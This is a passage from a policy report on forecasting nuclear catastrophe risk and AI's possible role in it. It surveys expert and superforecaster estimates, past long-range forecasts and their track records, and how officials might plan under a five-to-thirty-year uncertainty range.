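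This arithmetic is rough, because it combines medians from different people and only 36 experts gave usable answers about the effect of an invasion. When Williams and colleagues asked directly which rivalry would cause a catastrophe, participants put Russia and NATO first but spread the risk fairly evenly over five rivalries. The multipliers are also not purely causal, since an expert might raise her forecast after an invasion of Taiwan partly because it would show that China's leaders were willing to take big risks.

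### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

The experts' median was five times as high as the superforecasters', and the definition of catastrophe cannot explain the gap because both groups answered the same question. Superforecasters gave Iran a slightly higher chance of acquiring nuclear weapons than the experts did, so they were not more optimistic about everything. The two groups largely agreed on how much a war between Russia and the United States would raise the risk, but disagreed much more about whether such a war would happen.

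Experts and superforecasters differed most on accidents and mistakes. The median expert gave a 1 per cent chance of a deliberate nuclear attack by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 0.5 per cent. For an attack launched because a country wrongly believed it was under attack, the medians were 1.3 and 0.1 per cent. For an accidental nuclear explosion, they were 1 and 0.05 per cent. Faulty warning software would make a mistaken attack more likely, so one of the risks that AI could affect soonest is also one on which the two groups differed most.

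Part of this gap may come from how people use small numbers. The experts' median was 1 per cent for a deliberate attack, for an accidental explosion and for a non-state group acquiring a weapon, but three such different events are unlikely to be equally probable. Some experts may write "1 per cent" to mean "very unlikely", while superforecasters have more practice at telling 1 in 100 from 1 in 2,000. If so, the experts' forecasts for rare events are probably too high.

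Selection could also widen the gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates. People who think nuclear war is likely have more reason to make a career of preventing it, and perhaps to spend nine hours on a survey about it. Consistent with this, experts who worked for advocacy organisations tended to give higher forecasts and those with government affiliations lower ones, although the differences were not statistically significant. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next few months, for which it is often correct to predict that nothing dramatic will happen. That habit could lead them to underestimate the risk of a rare disaster over 20 years.

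The historical record does not show which forecasts are right. Participants who gave low forecasts stressed that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while some who gave higher ones cited near misses. Counts of near misses differ widely. One list has 24 between 1956 and 2016, an average of one every two and a half years. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais counted only three cases since 1945 in which leaders very seriously considered using nuclear weapons, an average of one every 24 years.

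The absence of any catastrophe so far is weak evidence about which group is right. If the annual rate had been 0.05 per cent since 1945, the chance of reaching 2024 without a catastrophe would have been 96 per cent. At 0.26 per cent, it would have been 82 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now be only 54 per cent confident in the lower one. Reaching 2045 without a catastrophe would barely help either, since both groups think that will probably happen.

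### Why debate did not settle it

In 2022 experts and superforecasters debated the chances of various catastrophes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but the debate did little to bring their estimates closer together. They estimated, among other things, the probability that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least 10 per cent by 2050. Williams and colleagues report a median of 3.4 per cent among the 12 nuclear experts and 1.8 per cent among the 88 superforecasters.

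Debate may have achieved so little partly because superforecasters seem to have already known roughly what experts believed, and disagreed anyway. In the 2024 survey, Williams and colleagues asked everyone to guess the experts' median forecast of catastrophe, and the superforecasters guessed more accurately than the experts did. Hearing the experts' views again in a debate would give them little reason to change their minds. Neither side could produce the kind of evidence that usually ends an argument, because the only nuclear war to study is the one in 1945.

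The tournament also casts some doubt on the superforecasters' 1 per cent. Any war that killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, would also pass the 10 million threshold, so the smaller catastrophe should be at least as likely as the larger one, and probably much more likely. Yet the superforecasters' annual rate was about 0.06 per cent for the larger catastrophe in 2022 and 0.05 per cent for the smaller one in 2024. Different people took part, which could explain some of the discrepancy, but superforecasters may also give a similar, very small probability to any nuclear disaster, however large.

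Definitions matter more in comparisons with other surveys. In 2005 the median answer of 79 security experts was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2 per cent a year. That is more than eight times the experts' rate in 2024, but the 2005 survey asked about an attack of any size, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

### How much could policy help?

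In the second survey, Williams and colleagues asked all participants about six general policies. They told participants to consider only each policy's effects and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between governments. The last two columns of the table give the chance of adoption if governments decide within about three years.

| Policy | Risk reduction: experts | Risk reduction: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
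| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Reviews by each nuclear state of how it might launch by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Limits on high-risk AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| All nuclear states ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| US president no longer able to order a nuclear strike alone | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
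| Treaty ending production of material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

The most popular policy was the encrypted communications network, which would let leaders of all nuclear states talk to each other and would be built to survive physical damage and cyberattacks. Supporters cited the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that communication matters. Sceptics pointed out that governments have sometimes failed to use the hotlines they already have.

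The experts expected the policies' effects to overlap. If each of the six policies cut the remaining risk by the percentage estimated for it alone, together they would cut the risk by about 65 per cent, but the median expert estimate was 50 per cent. Experts with more years of experience expected smaller reductions. The estimates depend on the choice of policies, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list favoured restraint over stronger deterrence.

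Percentage reductions can also make the benefits sound larger than they are. The median expert thought the network would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points, and the median superforecaster by 0.1. These estimates assume that governments build the network, which both groups considered unlikely. The median expert thought that spending $500 million to promote it would raise the chance of adoption from 15 to 25 per cent.

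### What the survey asked about AI

Only one of the 23 policies in the survey was about AI, and none of the questions covered how much AI adds to the risk.

Under the AI policy, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States would agree on how to assess the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, then stop any uses they judged too risky. AI's share of nuclear risk could be larger than the 20 per cent reduction the experts forecast, because the policy would not affect AI that tracks missile trucks or helps a new state build a bomb, and four nuclear states would be outside it. It could also be smaller, because some participants counted the goodwill that an agreement would create, despite instructions not to.

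In the published results, 78 per cent of experts thought this policy would reduce the risk and none thought it would increase it. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Williams and colleagues treated any forecast that the policy would increase risk as a probable mistake, and dropped or corrected it unless the participant's written reasons supported it. Their appendix mentions several people who suggested the policy might increase risk, including one who argued that AI could make nuclear weapons safer.

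The participants also disagreed about whether there was any risk for the policy to prevent. Several thought no government intended to put AI into its nuclear command system. One called the policy a prudent measure against risks 30 to 40 years away. Another worried more about leaders receiving false information from outside the command system during a crisis than about AI inside it.

Three other questions were relevant to AI, though none of them required it:

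- **Submarines.** Participants considered what would happen if most of an expert panel agreed in 2030 that better tracking had made Chinese, Russian or American missile submarines significantly less reliable. The median expert would raise her forecast by about a tenth, from 5 to 5.5 per cent, although a quarter of the experts would at least double theirs. The median superforecaster would not change his.
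- **Human control.** The median expert and the median superforecaster would not change their forecasts if every declared nuclear state promised to keep humans in control of launching nuclear weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** An agreement between at least two nuclear states not to attack each other's command systems would lower the median expert's forecast by about a tenth. It would not change the median superforecaster's.

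The submarine question was narrow, which may help explain a result that seems surprising given how much deterrence depends on these boats. It covered only the next few years, and a fleet could become less reliable without being easy to destroy. It also excluded fear of future vulnerability. If American commanders announced in 2028 that their submarines would be unsafe by 2035, the announcement would not count, even though it could immediately make a crisis more dangerous.

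Some participants brought up AI themselves when explaining their forecasts. For example, those who thought a non-state group was more likely to acquire a weapon said language models could make expertise easier to obtain. Others replied that such a group would still struggle to get nuclear material.

### Forecasts of AI in nuclear command systems

Forecasters on Metaculus, a platform that scores people's predictions, have answered more direct questions about AI and nuclear weapons. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) questioned some of the platform's most accurate forecasters for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organisation. The median forecast was a 20 per cent chance that the United States would make a neural network an essential part of its nuclear command system by 2028, and a 15 per cent chance that China would.

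These figures are lower than the forecasters' real expectations, because an event counted only if credible public reports confirmed it by 2038. One forecaster gave the United States a 60 per cent chance of adopting the technology and a 35 per cent chance that the public would find out if it did, or 21 per cent overall. The same forecaster gave 70 and 15 per cent for China, or about 10 per cent overall. The overall figure is therefore higher for the United States, even though the forecaster thought China was more likely to adopt the technology.

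The rules also covered neural networks that differ greatly in danger, from those that clean up a noisy signal to those that select targets. Forecasters thought early uses might be limited, with older software running alongside to check the results. Cleaning up a signal could even reduce the risk of a false alarm, so a high chance of adoption does not imply a high chance of harm.

Wehsener and colleagues also asked when each country would put weapons on an uncrewed naval vessel outside tests and exercises, since this might show a greater willingness to trust AI. The median dates were September 2025 for the United States and May 2026 for China. Secrecy was a problem too, because some forecasters thought both countries might already have done so. The forecasters put the chance of an air or naval clash between American and Chinese forces before 2028 at 19 per cent, but Wehsener and colleagues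 did not ask how AI would affect that chance.

### Would deterrence survive AGI?

The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024) is about a much bigger change. In late October 2025, the forecast was 30 per cent, based on 34 forecasters.

This forecast is conditional on AGI and covers the point five years after it arrives, so it would apply to about 2033 if AGI arrived in 2028 and about 2055 if it arrived in 2050. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. Multiplying that by the conditional probability gives a 12 per cent chance that AGI will arrive by then and that deterrence will no longer hold five years later. But the two groups may have defined AGI differently, so the result is only a rough guide.

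Deterrence could also stop working without a war, for instance if one country became able to disarm another and used that ability to make demands. Metaculus forecasters seem to think most such outcomes would not involve a world war. On a related question listed beside will_aldred's, 60 forecasters gave an 8 per cent chance that a third world war would have happened within five years of AGI.

In answer to another question, 23 forecasters estimated when the first nuclear attack would come if there was at least one by 2100. Their median answer was November 2035, with a range from November 2028 to November 2054. That range is about 3 to 29 years from the time of the forecast, close to this report's period of five to thirty years, although the question did not mention AI. Uncertainty about when nuclear weapons will next be used can alone produce a range this wide.

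### The number that is missing

An official cannot tell from any of these forecasts how much of the risk is due to AI, or when the risk arises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one forecaster thinks AI makes no difference and that the risk of catastrophe is 0.26 per cent every year from 2025. Another thinks the risk is 0.1 per cent a year without AI, but that AI will raise it to 0.41 per cent a year from 2035. Both would put the risk of a catastrophe by 2045 at about 5 per cent. But the first expects a 1.3 per cent risk over the first five years and the second expects 0.5 per cent. The second also attributes about three of the five percentage points to AI.

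A survey could separate these views by asking for forecasts for several dates, then asking again on the assumption that militaries never use AI more than they do now. The difference would be AI's net effect, which would be negative for anyone who expected better warning systems to outweigh the dangers. A ratio would be the best way to compare each person's two answers. In 2024, experts and superforecasters disagreed fivefold about the overall risk but gave quite similar answers about how much a war between Russia and the United States would multiply it, so they might also agree more about AI's effect than about the total.

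Nobody could check the second set of forecasts against events, because they assume that militaries stopped adopting AI, which will not happen. Williams and colleagues faced a similar problem with forecasts for distant dates, and dealt with it partly by scoring how well participants predicted each other's answers. These scores can show who understands the field's opinions, but the whole field could still be wrong about AI.

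## How accurate have forecasts twenty or thirty years ahead been?

Researchers have seldom checked the accuracy of forecasts looking twenty years or more ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that forecasters often worded them too vaguely to be judged right or wrong. The most relevant tests cover the spread of nuclear weapons and the progress of military technology, and accuracy varies greatly with the kind of question.

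### Which countries would get the bomb?

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. He had asked how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The candidates included Iran, Japan, Sweden and, as a single entry, any terrorist group. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible border changes and secessions. Four people in the 1988 group and eleven in the 1997 group counted as proliferation experts because they said they had worked or written on the subject.

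Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. They compared people's forecasts with two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that gives every candidate the base rate, which is the share of candidates for which the change happened. The second rule has an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the base rate for the next 25 years.

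| Brier score, 25 years ahead (lower is better) | Experts | Non-experts | Base rate | No change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New nuclear powers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders and secession | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The experts clearly beat the non-experts and both rules at forecasting proliferation. On average, they gave a probability of 72 per cent to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9 per cent to those that did not. The non-experts gave 52 and 13 per cent. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders. The political scientist Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that proliferation is so technical that a well-informed outsider will miss important facts and overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb, whereas anyone who follows the news can judge a border dispute.

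The experts' successes all concerned India and Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which did so in 2006. India had already set off a nuclear device in 1974, and the other two had weapons programmes that specialists knew about. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that many states could build the bomb "but powerful forces deter them", that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves, and that North Korea was five to ten years away. This was impressive, but the experts had to judge which known programmes would succeed, rather than foresee a new technology or a country starting from nothing. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they asked easy questions about a placid period of history. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, so experts who took more time might do better.

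### Which weapons would exist by 2020?

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) tested forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. The five sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Kott and Perconti extracted 81 statements from them, such as a prediction that an army would use a robotic ground vehicle as a scout. Ten senior scientists, all civilian employees of the US Army, graded the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true).

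The average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, and those about physical things such as guns, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite a similar pattern in Richard Albright's study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright explained that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

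Kott and Perconti were lenient in counting a statement as entirely true if any country had a fully tested prototype by 2020, or if a company offered the system for sale. They therefore tested when a technology first worked rather than when it entered military use, so a forecast could be graded as correct even if no army had bought the weapon in quantity.

Vague wording also made forecasts more likely to be graded correct. One statement was that "a system will use automated target recognition", which almost any system in any country could satisfy. A navy couldn't learn from it whether software could pick out a submarine among whales and wrecks. Kott and Perconti dropped the vaguest statements, such as one about the "growing role of information", so their average covers only the forecasts that were clear enough to grade. They also deleted caveats, turning "it is possible, if research succeeds"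 into "will be available", which made the test harder because a forecast that something is possible can hardly fail. The claim that the oceans "may" become transparent by the 2030s is hard to prove wrong for the same reason.

The 0.76 figure is hard to judge because Kott and Perconti did not compare it with a simple rule, as Tetlock and colleagues did. They also did not count the technologies that forecasters failed to predict. They left out nuclear weapons and technology used only at sea or in the air, so the high score for sensors includes no forecasts about finding submarines.

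### O'Hanlon's A-minus

The largest share of those statements, 33, came from a book that Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution published in 2000. In it, he predicted how much 29 military technologies would improve by 2020. "Moderate" meant gains of up to a couple of tens of per cent, "high" meant roughly 50 to 100 per cent, and "revolutionary" meant that armed forces could do important things they previously could not attempt. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) reviewed these predictions and gave himself an A-minus.

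By his own revised ratings, he had been right about 19 of the 29 technologies. He was wrong about all eight that he had rated "high", because seven improved only moderately and the eighth, robotics, was revolutionary. He had rated radar and missiles "moderate", but they deserved "high". Someone who rated all 29 "moderate" would have been right about 24, but would have missed computers and robotics, the technologies that mattered most.

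O'Hanlon deserves more credit for his main argument that no general revolution in warfare was coming. He had also rejected claims in the 1990s that new sensors would make the oceans transparent, because light and radio waves penetrate water badly and sonar was a mature technology. In 2018 he judged that submarines were probably getting quieter faster than sonar was getting more sensitive. His scepticism is the closest thing to a past test of today's submarine forecasts, and it proved right for nearly two decades.

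O'Hanlon underestimated drones because he looked at each technology separately, but progress came from combining cheap computers with small components, and from wars that gave armed forces a reason to experiment. He also did not foresee how vulnerable those computers would be to cyberattack. Stupples' case for transparent oceans depends on combining many sensors and drones, so O'Hanlon's record is a stronger reason to doubt any single new sensor than to doubt the whole network.

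### Naming the year

Forecasters do much worse when they have to say when something will happen. Kott and Perconti cite a study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast period. A technology due in 20 years had to arrive between 14 and 26 years after the forecast. Only 14 per cent of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 or 39 per cent of shorter ones.

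The gap between 14 and 76 per cent probably has a lot to do with how success was defined in each test. In Kott and Perconti's test, a forecast that a weapon would appear by 2020 could count as a success even if the weapon appeared in 2003. Fye and colleagues would have counted the same forecast as a failure because the weapon arrived too early. Most of the dates in the debate about AI and nuclear weapons are the kind that Fye and colleagues tested.

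### Three nuclear forecasts

American intelligence analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came. By July 1948, according to the CIA's history of the episode, they gave mid-1950 as "the earliest possible date" and mid-1953 as "the most probable date". They repeated these dates in a report of 24 August 1949. The Soviet Union tested its bomb five days later, about ten months before their earliest possible date.

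The horizon was only five years, and the physics was known, since the United States had already built the same kind of weapon. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, points to very tight Soviet secrecy and to analysts so absorbed in Soviet intentions generally that nuclear work became marginal. In one estimate, the analysts described any projection of Soviet production ten years ahead as "at best educated guesswork". But the phrase "earliest possible" did not convey that doubt, and a government that relied on it would have ruled out a test in 1949.

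President John F. Kennedy made the best-known forecast of how nuclear weapons would spread. On 21 March 1963, a reporter asked him why he kept trying to negotiate a nuclear test ban. According to the Medford Mail Tribune (1963), an Oregon newspaper, he feared that there "may be 10 nuclear powers" by 1970, up from four, "unless we are successful", and that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. Five countries had tested a nuclear weapon by 1970, and Israel probably had untested ones. India's test in 1974 raised the total to six, or seven with Israel.

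People who quote the warning sometimes leave out its condition. Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, replaces "unless we are successful" with an ellipsis, which makes the warning sound like an unconditional prediction. Gard also quotes a later answer from the same news conference, in which Kennedy saw "the possibility" of 15, 20 or 25 nuclear nations in the 1970s. Because Kennedy used words like "may" and "possibility", neither statement was strictly wrong.

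Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist (not the Allison who co-wrote the model of hidden weapons programmes), made a more definite forecast in his book *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004). He judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within ten years was more likely than not if governments stayed on their current path. No such attack has happened.

### Did the warnings help to prevent what they predicted?

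Kennedy and Allison both hoped their forecasts would prove wrong. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty, and in a speech later in 1963 he said it would help against "the further spread of nuclear arms" (reproduced in Carnegie Endowment, 2003). The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban that August, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. Allison called nuclear terrorism "the ultimate preventable catastrophe" in his subtitle, and from 2010 world leaders held four summits on securing nuclear material.

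The case that prevention worked is stronger for Kennedy's warning, because many countries could have gone further than they did. Tetlock and colleagues list Sweden, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa among those that abandoned weapons programmes. Diplomacy was sometimes part of the reason they stopped, although alliances, cost and changes of government also mattered. But this doesn't show that Kennedy's warning changed the outcome. India and China built weapons anyway, and some of the others might have stopped without any treaty.

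There is much less evidence to study on nuclear terrorism. If the public record showed that capable groups had nearly obtained a weapon before someone stopped them, that would suggest better security prevented an attack. Without such evidence, it is at least as plausible that the task was always too hard for these groups, or that few of them wanted to try.

A warning with a condition attached can be impossible to refute, because the forecaster can claim to have been right if the disaster happens and to have helped prevent it if it doesn't. Poast gives the example of the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to war on a scale not seen since 1945. Mearsheimer had assumed that NATO would dissolve, but it expanded. Poast concludes that the forecast was "actually quite accurate", which is too generous, because the condition was never met and nobody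 knows whether the forecast was accurate. Forecasters can make such warnings easier to test by giving two probabilities, one if governments act and one if they don't, so that at least one can be checked against events.

### Eighty years without nuclear war

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 gives little help in choosing between the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts, and not much more in choosing between annual probabilities that differ tenfold. If the probability of nuclear war were a constant 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of 80 years without one would be 0.999^80, or 92 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would be 45 per cent.

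| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% | 3% |
| 1% | 45% | 26% |
| 2% | 20% | 45% |
| 4% | 4% | 71% |

The record makes a constant rate of 4 per cent a year or more look very unlikely, but it barely separates the two lowest rates, 0.1 and 1 per cent. Someone who first thought those two equally likely would now be 67 per cent confident in the lower one. The record would favour the lower rate by ten to one only if peace lasted about 250 years in all, until roughly 2200. Over the next 30 years, the two rates imply risks of 3 and 26 per cent, for which an official would plan very differently.

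The same reasoning counts more heavily against Allison, because he gave such a high probability. Suppose a reader in 2004 thought two estimates of the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack, 50 per cent per decade and 1 per cent per decade, were equally likely to be right. After 22 years without an attack, the reader's confidence in the higher figure should have fallen from 50 to 18 per cent. Forecasters who give a disaster a high probability soon lose credibility if it does not happen, but an estimate of 1 per cent a year can be wrong by a factor of ten without anyone being able to tell within a lifetime.

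A good score on a forecast of nuclear war doesn't show that the forecaster judged the risk correctly. In 1997 Tetlock asked forecasters to estimate the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The proliferation experts gave an average of 11 per cent and the others 18 per cent. The experts scored better, but only because their estimates were lower and no war happened. An answer of zero would have received a perfect score. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the others. They add that nobody can know whether the true risk in those years was 5 per cent a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5 per cent a year, there was a 28 per cent chance that all 25 years would pass without a nuclear war.

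Near misses could provide more data, but we would need to know how likely each one was to lead to war. The longer of the two counts mentioned earlier averages 0.4 cases a year. If each had a 5 per cent chance of leading to war, together they added 2 percentage points to the annual risk, but only 0.2 points if the chance was 0.5 per cent. A false alarm that an officer correctly dismissed could be evidence that the system is fragile or that its safeguards work. People's existing beliefs also affect how many near misses they see. In the 1997 group, those who thought deterrence was fragile also tended to see more occasions when the Cold War had come close to nuclear war.

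The annual chance of nuclear war has surely not stayed the same either. Suppose it was 2 per cent until 1990 and 0.1 per cent afterwards. The chance of 80 years without nuclear war would then be 39 per cent. If the two rates were reversed, it would be 47 per cent, so the peaceful record is little help in telling which case is true, even though the annual chance today would be twenty times as high in the second. If AI changes the risk in the 2030s, we will be able to infer little about the new rate from 80 years without advanced AI.

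### Where AI-nuclear forecasts fit

Forecasts that extend a long trend have done well, and the questions about AI and nuclear weapons that most resemble them are about computing and software. One example is whether software will get better at sorting satellite images over the next 20 years. Some caution is still warranted, because recent AI forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

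Forecasts about individual sensors are also fairly well grounded when they start from known physics. O'Hanlon's scepticism about transparent oceans held up for nearly 20 years, about as far ahead as Stefanick looks. But O'Hanlon thinks his method works because major weapons take about 20 years to develop, so anyone can see the next generation in today's laboratories. If AI made that development much faster, his method would work over a shorter period.

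A disarming first strike is likely to be much harder to forecast. It would need large amounts of physical hardware, which forecasters have found harder to predict than software. Armed forces would also have to combine many new systems in ways they have never tried, and O'Hanlon found such combinations the hardest thing to foresee.

Experts have shown that they can rank countries with known programmes or obvious motives by proliferation risk. That skill should still be useful for judging which governments would take advantage of help from AI. It has not been tested on programmes that stay hidden, and if AI made hiding easier, the people scoring the forecasts might not know which were right. Forecasts of crisis decisions and nuclear war have no record of success to rely on, because nobody can tell whether accurate ones reflected skill or luck.

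Precise dates deserve the most suspicion. A forecaster who says in 2026 that a capability will arrive in 2043, give or take five years, claims roughly the precision that Fye and colleagues required, and six out of seven long-range forecasts in their study fell short of it. Given that record, a range of five to thirty years is not obviously too wide.

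## How should officials act on a range this wide?

Forecasters have such a poor record on dates that officials will probably have to act before anyone can narrow the range of five to thirty years. They need to know whether a capability could arrive before a protective measure is ready, and how much more dangerous the world would be if it did, but they don't need to know the exact year.

### Starting now or waiting

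A measure's lead time is the time between deciding on it and having it in place. Suppose a quieter submarine takes 12 years and a backup communications link takes three. In the invented forecast of a new sensor, the AI, device and deployment stages took between 5 and 30 years in total, and ten of the 27 combinations took 12 years or less. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that the sensor never works, the chance that it arrives within 12 years is about 19 per cent. That is high enough to matter to a navy deciding whether to start work on the submarine.

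The navy could instead wait until the AI stage is complete. The other two stages would then take between 3 and 15 years, with a median of 8, so a 12-year programme would usually finish too late. The table gives the chance that the capability arrives by the time each measure is ready, allowing for the 50 per cent chance of failure.

| Lead time of the measure | Started now | Started when the AI stage ends |
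| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 years | 19% | 44% |
| 3 years | 0% | 6% |

Waiting is risky for the submarine but fairly safe for the communications link. An official who knew only the median of this forecast, which is 30 years once we allow for failure, might wrongly conclude that both could wait.

Waiting also works only if officials notice that the AI stage has ended. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that they would notice at once. In a briefing paper for a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he recalls that American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, but analysts still disagreed about whether the traces came from a weapon. Well after that, President Truman still seems to have doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb. If officials took two years to recognise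 the end of the AI stage and agree on a response, the three-year measure would in effect take five, and the chance that the capability arrived first, or in the same year, would rise from 6 to 17 per cent.

Governments have already made many of the decisions with the longest lead times. American defence plans took shape over decades when almost nobody foresaw broadly capable AI, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*. Officials may therefore get more protection from changing programmes already under way than from starting new ones. For example, they could leave room in a submarine for equipment nobody has designed yet.

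### How much would the risk rise?

A date doesn't measure how much the chance of war would change. The median nuclear expert's forecast of a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe over 20 years becomes 7.4 per cent over 30 years if the annual rate stays the same. The next table uses invented multipliers to show how the risk would change if AI raised that rate. A year at double the usual risk counts as two ordinary years, so if *n* is the total number of ordinary years, the risk is 1 − 0.95^(*n*/20).

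| Effect of AI on the annual risk | Equivalent ordinary years | Risk over 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 7.4% |
| Doubles from year 20 | 40 | 9.8% |
| Doubles from year 10 | 50 | 12.0% |
| Doubles from year 5 | 55 | 13.2% |
| Five times as high from year 20 | 70 | 16.4% |
| Five times as high for five years, then back to normal | 50 | 12.0% |

If the annual risk doubles in year 5 instead of year 20, the total risk over the period is 3.4 percentage points higher. If the annual risk still rises in year 20 but increases fivefold instead of doubling, the total goes up by about twice as much. How much a capability raises the risk may therefore matter more than whether it arrives in 2031 or 2046, which is what some experts argue over.

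In the last row, the date makes no difference. If submarines became easy to find for five years, until countermeasures restored their security, that period would add the same risk whether it began in 2030 or 2045. The government would want to know how long the danger might last and how quickly countermeasures could end it.

Officials can use the same arithmetic to value policies. If AI doubles the annual risk from year 10, a policy adopted today that cuts the risk by a fifth in every year would lower the 30-year risk from 12.0 to 9.8 per cent. Delaying AI's effect by ten years would lower it by the same amount. The median expert in the 2024 survey expected a cut of a fifth if every nuclear state reviewed how it might launch by mistake.

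### Should officials ask for a total?

The cryptographer Martin Hellman argued that leading scientific bodies should estimate how often nuclear deterrence can be expected to fail. According to Johns Hopkins APL, a defence research laboratory, his proposal eventually led to a study required by Congress. That study, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), reviews methods without carrying out a risk analysis, so it does not contain the estimate Hellman wanted. Its committee called the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "unclear". There is little direct evidence, and two leaders with the same estimate could reasonably choose different policies because they tolerate risk differently.

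The National Academies concluded that relative risks may be more useful to officials and easier to explain than absolute ones. A ministry might ask which of two investments would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch more, without first agreeing on how likely such a launch is. Absolute estimates are also hard to make complete. The National Academies' follow-up study, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), says that a reliable analysis must include, in principle, every way that present conditions could lead to the outcome. Nobody can list every way that AI might lead to nuclear war over thirty years, so an estimate that adds up the risks from known routes will probably be too low.

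Officials can choose between measures by comparing the proportion of the risk each would remove, but that isn't enough to decide how much to spend on all of them. A measure that removes a fifth of the risk lowers it by 1 percentage point if the risk is 5 per cent, but by only 0.2 points if it is 1 per cent. Hellman was right that a government needs some estimate of the total risk, even if it is only an order of magnitude. The National Academies describe one method that starts with extreme upper and lower bounds on the probability and narrows them step by step.

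### Agreement beneath a huge disagreement

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) provides the strongest evidence on how far apart the totals can be. Carnegie held three workshops in 2024, on American crises with North Korea, Russia and China, and 36 experts completed the exercise. Each workshop considered four crises set in 2029 that had already killed 25 people. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and finally a nuclear attack on a US state. They could also add paths that skipped stages.

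For one of the crises with China, participants' estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack on a US state differed by twenty orders of magnitude, and expertise did not explain the differences. If the crisis were replayed once a second, one participant's figures would imply an attack after about 11 seconds, while another's would imply a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

Part of the spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10 per cent chance gets a total of 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each a 1 per cent chance gets 1 in 10 billion. If neither expects any shortcuts, both would agree that cutting the probability of any one step by a tenth cuts the total by a tenth. People can therefore disagree widely about the total and still agree about where a reduction would do the most good.

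In the workshops, the three groups ranked the steps in a fairly similar order, with the steps after an adversary's nuclear alert near the top. But participants struggled to think of practical ways to stop a nuclear war once it had begun, and they would probably have made many of their suggestions anyway. The Carnegie Endowment considered nuclear alerts early in a crisis a more promising target. On average, participants' estimates implied a 40 to 45 per cent chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by the time an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert. Governments can also study real alerts.

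This is useful for AI policy because fear of AI could prompt an alert. A state that thinks its rival can track its missile trucks has a reason to move them early, and the rival's software may report the movement as preparation for an attack. Measures to prevent or explain early alerts could reduce this danger even if no one knows when the tracking will work. However, the ranking comes from only three one-day workshops, none of which varied the state of AI.

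### Planning without probabilities

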